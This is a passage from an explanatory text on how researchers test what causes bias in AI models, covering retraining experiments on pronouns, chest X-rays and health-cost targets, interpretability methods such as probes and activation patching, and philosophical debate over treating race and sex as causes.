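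One of their two tests was WinoBias, a set of sentences about pairs of occupations. In one sentence, a mover greets the librarian and then asks the librarian where to find the books. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to replace the second mention of "the librarian". A score of 1 means it always chose the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means it did so half the time. The other test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences.

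The edit reduced bias on both tests at every size and hardly affected the models' ability to predict ordinary text. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. In the engineer example, replacing every "he" in the last 7% of the text would raise the overall share of "she" from 10% to only about 16%. Text that a model reads late in training may therefore have a disproportionately large influence on it.

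The edit changed both which pronouns appeared with each occupation and how common feminine pronouns were overall. If half the stereotypes in WinoBias are male, a model that learned to always answer "her" would score 0.5, even if it still associated mechanics with men. This can't explain why the largest model scored below 0.5, but it could explain part of the fall in the other models' scores.

Nadkarni and colleagues were more selective. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation on which the model had shown bias, and treated male and female stereotypes separately. They repeated each run three times. To measure bias, they asked the model which of two people a pronoun referred to, and compared its accuracy when the answer fitted the stereotype with its accuracy when it didn't. The difference shrank in both sizes of model. It shrank for both male and female stereotypes,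 so a general preference for one pronoun is a less likely explanation.

The documents only had to contain the occupation and a pronoun, and the two might refer to different people. If an article about a male engineer also mentions his father, the swap changes "he" to "she" for the father too. A precise edit would require working out whom each pronoun refers to, which is the task that WinoBias tests.

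### Men's and women's chest X-rays

With medical images, which have no pronouns to swap, researchers can instead change whose images go into the training set. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise diseases in chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, but kept the number of images the same and gave men and women equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data, with three types of neural network and two public datasets, NIH and CheXpert.

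The performance measure was the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Models trained only on men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. When women made up a quarter of the training images, models still did significantly worse on women than when women made up half, and the same was true for men. Balancing the training data did not clearly reduce performance on either sex, because a model trained on equal numbers did about as well on each sex as one trained on that sex alone.

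This is strong evidence that the sex ratio can produce a gap, but it does not show that the ratio produced the gaps in models trained on the full datasets, where women are already more than 40% of patients. In some cases, even models trained only on women did worse on women than on men.

Differences in anatomy could also explain why models perform better on one sex. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, a 2024 review, explains that the shadow of the breast can hide part of the lung, which makes women's X-rays harder to read even for radiologists. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues tested this explanation in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023). They trained models on sets of images in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, using one image per patient because some patients had more than a hundred.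 For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, models trained on the NIH dataset did better on men whatever the sex ratio, while models trained on the CheXpert dataset did better on women. A difference caused by anatomy should favour the same sex in both datasets.

Weng and colleagues also cut off the lower two fifths of every image to remove the breasts, and the gap remained. When they trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the models were trained on. Something about the NIH images other than breast shadows seemed to be responsible.

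Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, proposed an explanation based on chest drains, the tubes doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. The models had learned to use a drain as a sign of the disease. In the NIH data, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women, which makes the men's cases easier to spot. In CheXpert, drains were about equally common among men and women with the disease, but 23.0% of men without it had one, compared with 14.7% of women. There, the drains should cause more false alarms for men, which fits the reversal that Weng and colleagues had found.

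When Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common among the men and women in the CheXpert test images, the gap was no longer significant. They conclude that the models' reliance on drains caused much of it. That is plausible, but they changed the test images, not the training data. Patients with drains may also differ in other ways, such as how ill they are. A stronger test would be to train new models on images in which drains do not predict the disease, and see whether the gap closes on the original test images.

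Later results show how much the gap depends on the model and the data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance on men in three datasets, including CheXpert. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found no notable difference between the sexes when they used a newer model to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH images. The model performed only slightly better on images with drains (0.840) than on those without (0.812), so it may have relied on drains less. They also warn that the software used to label which healthy lungs had drains beside them had missed a drain in three of the five images they inspected.

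Adding women's images might therefore not fix a gap caused by drains. The hospital would need to stop the model from relying on the drains.

### Changing what the model predicts

Developers also choose the training target, and a researcher can change it without changing the people or their records. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million people a year. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically.

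The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, with about the same accuracy for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that may include barriers to getting care and the way doctors treated them. A model that predicts spending therefore rates people who receive too little care as healthier than they are.

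To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on the same patients, with the same method and without using race. One predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They compared the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs from the top 3% |
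|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Flare-ups of chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the target almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but fewer of the most expensive patients were found. Because only the target changed, the experiment shows directly that the target affected who was selected. This finding applies to the researchers' own models, which were not exact copies of the commercial one.

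A better-known figure from the study is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from a model trained to correct the bias. The researchers replaced white patients who had qualified with sicker Black patients who had not, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target, because it may underestimate the needs of people who see a doctor less often and have undiagnosed illnesses. The choice of inputs matters too, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines it using the same case. For example, if living far from a hospital reduces spending but not illness, giving a model each patient's address may help it predict cost but make it worse at identifying the sickest patients.

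*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared language models trained on the same text with two different targets, filling in missing words and predicting the next word. The models that filled in missing words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. But the test worked differently for the two kinds of model, which may explain part of the difference.

### Cost, model size and unintended changes

Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain their models with little compute, but each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the 40 runs in the earlier example would require 12 trillion. Starting every run from the same checkpoint, with 7% of training left, reduces this to 0.84 trillion. However, the runs then share the first 93% of their training, so their results will vary less than those of independent runs, and they show only the effect of text used late in training. Nadkarni and colleagues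 edited a short stretch near the beginning of pretraining, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the end.

Cost is also why these experiments use small models. The effect of swapping pronouns grew with size in the Pythia models, so experiments on small models may underestimate the effect in large ones. The models employers use have also gone through post-training, which could hide or change a bias learned earlier.

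An edit may also change more than the researcher intended. In another experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues had to replace every document that mentioned the people or things involved, 17% to 44% of the text, to completely stop a model from learning a set of facts. Replacing that much text also changes the mix of topics and words in the training data. To check for this, they tested the model on other facts, and its accuracy barely changed. Brunet and colleagues' random removals were a similar check, but they controlled only for the amount of text. Removing articles about male scientists, for example, also removes articles about science, so a closer comparison would remove the same number of science articles that are not about men.

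Changing the sex ratio of a set of X-rays raises the same difficulty. Larrazabal and colleagues gave men and women equal numbers of cases of each disease but did not match the sexes on chest drains. Adding women's images therefore also changed how often a drain appeared with a collapsed lung in the training data.

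## Interventions on the inside of a model

Retraining can show that part of a model's data caused a gap between groups, and a paired test can show that a name changes a model's decisions. Neither shows how the name affects the decision, which matters because a model that responds to the sex a name suggests needs a different repair from one that responds to social class. Researchers such as Vig and colleagues therefore look for the step inside the model that produces the effect. On the strictest view, researchers know a bias pathway only once they have found that step, changed it and seen the output change.

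### Reading gender from activations

The simplest way to look for such a step is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. To build one for gender, a researcher runs the model on many texts about men and women, records the activations h at one layer, and fits a weight w to each of them and a constant b:

Probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

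The probe answers "woman" when the score is above zero. If it is usually right about new texts, the layer contains information about gender.

The model may still not use that information. A screener that decides only on years of experience also has to process the applicant's name, and the name leaves a trace that a probe can find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes such traces as leftovers from earlier processing, which later layers may never use.

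In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that probes can detect a property that could not help a model with its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence followed from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Probes could then tell the tense of new sentences from the models' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes did about as well on models trained with both tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with, since accuracy was 60% to 63% when models started with random vectors. Similarly, a hiring screener built on a pretrained language model may carry information about gender from pretraining that has no role in its decisions.

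Internal readings can even suggest the opposite of what a model does. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) studied four models that take both images and text. A probe trained on pictures of people whose sex was visible reached 97% accuracy. The researchers then used more than 800 generated pictures of people at work whose sex could not be seen. When they made the models guess, all four called the hairdresser male in at least 88% of pictures and the babysitter male in at least 72%.

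Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the activations for each patch of a picture with the vectors of words such as "man" and "wife". By this measure, the models often associated babysitters with women, even though they answered "male". The female association was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. The researchers think later layers suppress it. Those layers might instead store it in a form that the comparison with words does not detect.

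In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared the information that can be read from a model's activations with the information the model uses. Robbani asked the language model Mistral-7B to predict how groups such as young Democrats would answer survey questions. A probe on a single attention head gave predictions 21% to 31% closer to the real survey than the model's own answers. But replacing the group in the prompt with a completely different one moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their average error. Replacing only that head's activations never reliably moved the answers towards those of the new group.

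When Robbani replaced all 32 heads in a layer, the clearest effect was for groups defined by race and political ideology. The model's internal map of those groups was among the least accurate. These tests used only 12 pairs of groups for each combination of traits. They also changed one layer at a time, so they could have missed effects spread over several layers.

### From "nurse" to "man"

Vig and colleagues avoided the problem by changing activations as well as reading them. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. GPT-2's probabilities of 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she" after "The nurse said that" give a ratio of about 0.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. They then changed "nurse" to "man", which raised "he" to 31.5% and lowered "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined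 the total effect as the proportional change:

Total effect = 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Part of this effect comes from ordinary grammar. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have a ratio of 1, and "man" would still raise it to 13.1, for a total effect of 12.1. So some of the components that carry the effect may be needed to choose the right pronoun for a man.

To find out how much of the effect passes through a component, the researchers set the word and the component separately. The component could be an attention head, or a neuron, which in this study is one of the numbers in a layer's output. Let R(word, component) be the ratio when the model receives one word but the component has the value it would have for another:

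Direct effect = R(man, nurse)/R(nurse, nurse) − 1

Indirect effect = R(nurse, man)/R(nurse, nurse) − 1

For example, a researcher runs the model on "The man said that" and saves the values of a few neurons. The researcher then runs it on "The nurse said that", replaces those neurons' values with the saved ones and recomputes the later layers. If the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21, the indirect effect is 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To measure the direct effect, the researcher runs the model on "The man said that" but holds the same neurons at their values for "The nurse said that". If the ratio is then 12.6, the direct effect is 12.6/0.14 − 1 = 89, so most of the effect bypasses these neurons.

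The researchers tested neurons on 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 occupations. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 in an untrained copy with random parameters, so the effect came from training rather than the model's design.

To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" had a total effect of 0.25 in the trained model and 0.07 in the untrained one. This contrast is less impressive, especially because the researchers had removed sentences with negative or very small effects. With those included, the trained model's effect was 0.115.

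They then selected heads one at a time, always adding the one that increased the indirect effect most. Changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. One influential head directed attention from the pronoun to the person who fitted the stereotype, and another directed it to the other person. Many of the remaining 134 heads reduced the effect, partly cancelling the contribution of others, so a few well-chosen heads could match the total.

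Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing every neuron, and more than half of that 4% were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This is partly because the researchers changed neurons at the position of the occupation, and replacing every number that represents "nurse" before the first layer is the same as replacing the word.

### Running both versions of the same case

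Unlike researchers who study people, Vig and colleagues could run the same sentence with either word and with the component in either state. Because they set the component's value themselves, no hidden trait of the sentence could influence both that value and the result, the way applicants' unrecorded preferences did at the invented university. They didn't have to assume anything about confounders, and needed many sentences only to check whether a result was typical.

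This certainty applies to the particular change they made. A model that receives "nurse" while some of its neurons are set to the values they have for "man" may be in a state that no ordinary sentence would produce. The output shows what the model does in that state, which could differ from how it normally arrives at "she".

### Activation patching

Researchers now usually call this method activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs, which for the nurse example would be:

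1. In the clean run, the model receives "The nurse said that", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives "The man said that", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it receives "The man said that" again, but the researcher replaces one component's activations with those saved from the clean run.

If "she" becomes more likely in the third run than in the second, that component carries some of the difference between the sentences. The researcher repeats the third run for every component and compares the results.

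Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. If a researcher changes "Emily" to "Greg" on a résumé, patching does not find the components that recognise the document as a résumé, because they do the same thing in both runs. It does find components that respond to the age or class suggested by the names, so, like the paired test it starts from, it cannot separate the effects of age or class from the effect of gender.

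*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the patch also matters. Suppose a screening model marks down a woman's application for an engineering job but not a man's application for a nursing job. Suppose also that one attention head responds to the name and another to the job.

| Patch | If the penalty needs both heads | If either head is enough |
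|---|---|---|
| Copy one head from the woman's application into the man's | No change | Penalty appears |
| Copy one head from the man's application into the woman's | Penalty disappears | No change |

A researcher who patched in only one direction could therefore conclude that neither head mattered. Models also have backup heads, which take over when a researcher disrupts another head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally contributes 10 points would lower the result by only 3.

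### Noise, words and measures

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key words, instead of using a different sentence. They then restored one part of the model at a time to see which parts brought back the right answer. They called this causal tracing, though some researchers use that name for patching in general.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a model's input, adding noise and replacing words, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". When they looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as replacing words did. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training. To test this, they used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The attention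 heads that copy the answer normally gave the right name 58% of their attention, but with noise they divided it almost evenly between the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the heads that guide these copying heads repaired the answer fully when the input was corrupted with a different name, but only about halfway when it was corrupted with noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible.

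Yahia and colleagues used noise to trace bias in language models. They restored five or seven neighbouring layers at once, because restoring only one may have little effect. This makes a weak effect easier to see but harder to locate. In one of Zhang and Nanda's comparisons, the peak effect of restoring a group of layers together was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the peak from summing the individual layers' effects.

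The choice of measure can also make a component seem unimportant. After "The man said that", the probability of "she" is 2.4%, so a component that suppresses "she" can lower it by at most 2.4 points. The logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", has no such limit. It is about −2.0 for the nurse and 2.6 for the man, and it changes by the same amount whenever the ratio halves or doubles. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because they found that measuring probability missed a head that works against the correct answer.

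Van Koevering and Field used a broader measure to look for the effect of gendered writing style inside a model. They replaced one layer's activations with those from the same request written in the other style, then measured how much all the output probabilities changed. Replacing activations in layers 0 to 7 caused the largest changes. Probes could also detect the style in those layers, and the researchers concluded that the model uses the information the probes detected. This is plausible, but the replacement transferred every difference between the two requests, including any the probes did not detect. The measure also counts every change in the answer, whether or not it disadvantages anyone.

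### Searching for components that work together

Testing components separately works well if their effects add up. Vig and colleagues found that the separate effects of attention heads in GPT-2 added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. The separate effects of neurons in the small version of GPT-2 added up to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.

Testing every combination of heads is impractical, because there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose 10 heads from 144. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave each component a setting between 0 (keep its own value) and 1 (take the value from the other sentence). Their method adjusts all the settings together to increase the effect, while a growing penalty pushes each one towards 0 or 1 and limits how many stay at 1.

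On GPT-2 medium, the method selected a tenth of the attention heads in 1.6 minutes, with an effect of 0.203. Adding the best remaining head at each step produced an effect of 0.208 but took about six hours to select 40% of the heads. Choosing the heads with the largest individual effects produced 0.191, so interactions between heads mattered only a little.

They seemed to matter far more for neurons. The table shows the effects in the small version of GPT-2, on sentences like "The nurse said that".

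| Largest share of neurons changed | Neurons with the largest separate effects | Neurons selected together |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 30 | 48 |
| 5% | 85 | 146 |
| 10% | 127 | 1,320 |
| 15% | 141 | 8,655 |

Yan and colleagues take the larger numbers as a sign that their method is better at finding critical neurons. But changing the word, and with it every neuron, has an effect of only 112. Changing only the 15% of neurons that their method selects has an effect about 77 times as large, because the method leaves out neurons that would reduce the effect. In the largest version of GPT-2, the figure reaches 660 billion. Changing the selected neurons pushes the model much further than the word "man" does, so the size of the effect is poor evidence of how the model normally responds to "nurse".

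To explain the bias, a researcher could look for the smallest set of neurons that reproduces the effect of changing a word in a sentence, and test that set on new sentences. Yan and colleagues say their method can also search for the smallest set that reaches a chosen effect.

Different sets of heads may have similar effects. In the small model, a joint search and a ranking of heads by their separate effects each selected a fifth of the heads. Of all the heads selected by at least one method, only 44% were selected by both. Yet the effects were almost the same, at 0.115 for the joint search and 0.111 for the ranking. A claim that bias is located in particular heads should therefore come with evidence that other heads would not have as large an effect.

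### Choosing what to repair

Developers want to use these methods to decide which part of a model to alter. Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, tried this with GLIP, a model that finds objects in pictures. GLIP falsely reported pets and furniture more often in pictures of women, and vehicles more often in pictures of men. Adding up these differences over 66 kinds of object gave a bias score of 1.434, compared with 0.278 between random halves of the men's pictures.

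Masking the people in the pictures lowered the bias score by about 33%, and replacing words such as "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it by about 15%. Roughly half of the masking effect passed through the attention heads in the part of the model that processes images. The researchers then blurred gender in the image and text parts of the model by averaging each part's output for the original input with its output for a version with the sex reversed. Doing this for images reduced the bias score by 22%, compared with 8% for text, and hardly affected how well the model found objects.

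Here the part with the larger measured effect was also the better one to repair. But with only two parts, the two rankings could match by chance, and masking a person also removes their clothes, posture and anything they are holding. Text may have mattered less because GLIP received only a list of object names.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, made a more detailed comparison, with a less encouraging result. They asked eight models questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", naming either the right or the wrong sex. To measure each layer's mediated effect, they partly replaced its activations for the wrong question with those for the right one. The effects of the layers varied with the question's wording. In InstructBLIP-7B, the layers that process images had almost no effect when the question named an occupation,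 but had the largest effects when it did not.

In another model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, they also reduced some of the weights in six layers by 30%, one layer at a time, and measured the change in a bias score that started at 0.326.

| Layer | Size of mediated effect | Change in bias score after weakening the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Language 0 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| Language 16 | 0.069 | 0.003 |
| Language 31 | 0.076 | 0.182 |
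| Vision 0 | 0.039 | 0.183 |
| Vision 15 | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Vision 23 | 0.040 | 0.161 |

Language layer 16 had the second-largest mediated effect, but weakening it barely changed the bias score. Zhao and colleagues report a weak correlation of 0.33 between the layers' mediated effects and the changes in score from weakening them. The values in their table give about −0.18, though six layers are too few to estimate a correlation well. Zhao and colleagues also count the changes as reductions in bias, but by their formula a positive change means that the score rose, so it is unclear whether weakening any layer helped. Whichever sign is right, layer 16 shows that a layer can have a large mediated effect even if weakening it changes little.

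The two columns can disagree because they show the effects of different interventions. Patching gives a layer the activations it would have for another question, while reducing its weights changes how it processes every question. Other layers may also compensate for a weakened one. A large mediated effect is therefore a reason to try altering a component, but the developer still has to make the change and measure both the model's bias and its performance. Zhao and colleagues did not measure performance, and warn that weakening the vision layers may only have made the model worse at recognising what was in the pictures.

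## The objection that race and sex cannot be varied like other causes

When researchers change "Emily" to "Greg" on a résumé, or draw an arrow from sex to admission in a causal diagram, they treat sex as something that could have been different while the rest of the applicant stayed the same. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu think these researchers misunderstand what sex and race are.

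Their objection doesn't depend on whether anyone can change a person's race in practice. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that researchers can get round that difficulty. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up and a shop gives him a newspaper for free. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that comparing how someone is treated when they appear Black and when they appear white can reveal discrimination, but denies that it does so by isolating the effect of race.

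### Modularity

A causal model is modular if a researcher can change one mechanism without changing the others. The invented university had one equation for the choice of department and another for admission. To predict what would happen if everyone applied to the easier department, a researcher fixes the choice of department and leaves the admission equation alone. The gap then falls from 30 points to 10. This prediction assumes that the department would still take 10 points off a woman's chances when half of its applicants were women. If staff marked women down partly because so few of them applied, the penalty would shrink and the prediction would be wrong.

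A modeller could fix this example by adding the share of women as a variable. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that adding variables cannot fix the deeper problem, which is that some of the things models treat as effects of sex are part of what sex is.

### Effects of a category and parts of it

When a thrown rock causes a window to break, the rock and the window exist separately, and the throw comes before the break. The two hydrogen atoms in a water molecule, by contrast, are part of what water is, rather than a cause of the molecule being water. If a chemist removes one of them, the remaining hydroxide ion may behave quite differently from water.

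Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the distinction to religion. One Catholic can stop attending Sunday Mass and still be a Catholic, so a researcher can easily vary attendance for an individual. But a modular diagram implies that every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects. They find this absurd, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is.

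Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. Fewer women than men apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. A causal diagram would show these patterns as effects of sex, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider them part of what it means to be a woman in this society. They support this by asking why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it is one person's quirk. If schools and employers everywhere steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobes would become a category that needed protection. It would need protection because of the same kind of patterns that the diagram treats as effects of the category and separates from it.

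The argument has five steps:

1. On the causal view, a decision discriminates by sex if it would have been different had the person's sex, and nothing else, been different.
2. A causal model can answer that question only if it is modular.
3. Sex and race are social categories that consist partly of what the models call their effects, such as people's schooling, neighbourhoods and choice of subject.
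4. Nobody can change a category while leaving its parts as they were, or change its parts and be sure of keeping the same category.
5. "The same person, but of another race" therefore does not describe any definite person, and there is no separate effect of race to measure.

The third step is the easiest to reject. Someone can believe that society gave race its meaning and still think that an individual's race depends only on appearance and ancestry, not on schooling. The fourth step depends on scale. An experimenter who edits one résumé does not change what race means in society, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such edits are possible. They reply that researchers want to learn about general causes from individual cases. The argument is therefore most convincing against predictions about a society in which the patterns have changed, such as one where women and men choose the same subjects.

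### Choosing what stays the same

Even in a small experiment, the researcher has to decide what should change along with race. Kohler-Hausmann considers a study that gives a Black and a white applicant the same high-school diploma. Because segregation and neglect have left schools in Black neighbourhoods worse on average, an employer may read the same diploma differently for the two applicants. The researcher could name a well-known, mostly white school for both, but the employer might then suspect that the Black applicant had benefited from affirmative action. The researcher could instead name an integrated school, but such a school may be unusual in the applicants' city. Test scores are another option, but they also reflect unequal schooling.

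There is some evidence that employers read credentials differently depending on an applicant's apparent race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* that in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a better résumé raised callbacks more for white names than for Black ones.

Should a study that changes the name on a résumé also change the school? Suppose a screener passes résumés that are otherwise identical at the following rates. Howard is a historically Black university in Washington.

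| Name | Harvard | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | 60% | 52% |
| Jamal | 55% | 50% |

Changing only the name lowers the pass rate by 5 points for Harvard graduates and 2 points for Howard graduates. Changing both the name and the university lowers it by 10 points. All three figures are correct, but they measure different effects. A researcher who keeps the university the same assumes that employers may take it into account. If Howard graduates do the job just as well, there is no good reason to prefer Harvard graduates, and a study that changed only the name would miss most of the problem. If they do it less well, the employer can defend the preference, although unequal schooling may have caused the difference. A researcher testing software can easily run all four combinations of name and university and report each result, without calling any of them the effect of race.

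Kohler-Hausmann argues that a study of this kind is evidence of discrimination because most people believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment whatever their race. The word "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, so a measurement alone cannot establish that discrimination occurred. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) adds that researchers compare Greg with Jamal, rather than Katie with Claire, because they already know which names have a social history.

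*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) raises a similar problem about statements such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." To judge the statement, we have to decide what else would be different if Nora were not Latina. In one of the paper's examples, Nora earns $40,000 and would have got the loan if she earned $60,000. Suppose the lender considers only income. The statement is then false if a non-Latina Nora would still earn $40,000, but true if she would earn $60,000 because she had better opportunities.

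Kasirzadeh and Smart want developers to write down, before they use a counterfactual test, what they take race to be, whom they consulted, why they keep the rest of the person the same, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. They also suspect that only an outdated biological theory of race fits these tests. That seems too strong for tests of software, because a researcher can change the race stated in a file without any theory of race, although the theory matters when the researcher interprets the result.

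### Changing only the signal

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed that researchers study the effect of perceived race instead of race itself. In a hiring study, the employer is then the subject of the experiment, which begins when the employer learns the applicant's apparent race. The applicant's education and work history are already settled by then, so the researcher can keep them the same.

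This approach requires a clear moment of perception, which some decisions lack. Kohler-Hausmann points out that police commanders deciding where to send patrols already know the racial make-up of each neighbourhood. The moment also determines what a researcher should adjust for. In 2015, a federal judge found an analysis of 20,059 traffic stops in North Carolina unsatisfactory, partly because it did not account for differences in drivers' behaviour that officers could see only after stopping them. But officers who have noticed a driver's ethnicity may judge the same behaviour differently, so adjusting for their judgements could hide discrimination.

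Mossé and colleagues think the proposal faces the same problem, because if schooling is part of race, then perceptions of schooling are part of perceptions of race. They raise a related objection to Naftali Weinberger's proposal, which treats names as signals that race produces and that researchers can change separately. To avoid the problem altogether, Weinberger would also have to treat schools, wealth and social position as signals. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, which is the view the sceptics reject.

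The reply works better for software than for people. A researcher can change a name in a file and be certain that the rest of the input is the same, without settling what race is. If the name changes how a diploma affects the model's output, that change is part of the name's effect, and the four-way comparison above can measure it. But treating the name's effect as an effect of race requires further argument.

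### Changing the starting conditions

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use backtracking counterfactuals to avoid changing anyone's race or sex. With this method, they leave every equation in a model as it is and ask what different starting conditions would have led to a different outcome.

In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group, but hires people in the minority only if their qualification score is above a threshold. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The method has four steps:

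1. Keep the applicant's group fixed, along with anything else the applicant could not have changed.
2. Draw many alternative values for what the applicant could have changed, here the qualification score.
3. Put each value through the employer's unchanged rule, and keep the ones that lead to a job offer.
4. Compare the scores that remain for each group.

In the majority, every score leads to an offer, so the average score among those with offers remains 0. In the minority, only scores above 0 lead to an offer, and the average among those with offers is about 0.8. The comparison shows that the minority face a higher bar, and it doesn't depend on what would happen if one of them belonged to the majority.

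The method does not replace any equation, so it does not need the modularity assumption. But the second step varies a person's qualifications while keeping their group the same, and a sceptic who considers schooling part of race could object to that too. The researcher must also make a moral judgement about which qualifications to count as opportunities.

The method is also less useful for finding out what a model contributed to a gap. In one simulation, applicants' qualifications depended partly on circumstances related to their age. When Bynum and colleagues counted those qualifications as opportunities, none of their models met the standard of equal opportunity, and they note that even random predictions would fail it. An unfair result can therefore come from inequality among the applicants, even if the model treats them alike.

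### Race as a high-level variable

Mossé and colleagues agree that a single model should not contain race and its parts as separate variables. They instead use two models, one more detailed than the other, and a rule that connects them. They call this causal abstraction.

One reply to this objection uses the example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, crimson and scarlet make the bird peck, while cyan and turquoise do not. In a simpler model, red makes it peck and blue does not. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but this is not a problem because colour and shade are in different models. The simpler model is accurate because every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue has the same effect on the bird.

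The method would apply to the screener as follows:

1. The detailed model contains the name, the university and the pass rate.
2. The simpler model contains only race and the pass rate.
3. A rule called an alignment assigns each combination of name and university to a race. Mossé and colleagues suggest using the race of most people who have such a résumé. Suppose this is white for Greg from Harvard and Black for the other three combinations.
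4. The researcher checks whether the models are causally consistent, which means that every detailed change that counts as a change of race has the same effect.

The screener fails this check because the three ways of changing the white résumé to a Black one lower the pass rate by different amounts (5, 8 and 10 points). Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, where nearly all the effects are close to their average, which here is about 7.7 points. Whether 5 and 10 are close enough depends partly on how the researcher wants to use the average. The researcher could also divide the Black résumés into smaller categories and report an effect for each.

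This is a good answer to the claim that an effect of race makes no sense, because it shows how race can be a cause even if names and schools are part of it. But it does not show that race meets the condition in practice. Mossé and colleagues call it an open question whether any plausible alignment would stay consistent across different settings. A researcher could begin to answer that question for a screening model by testing it with many names, schools and neighbourhoods and checking how much the effects differ.

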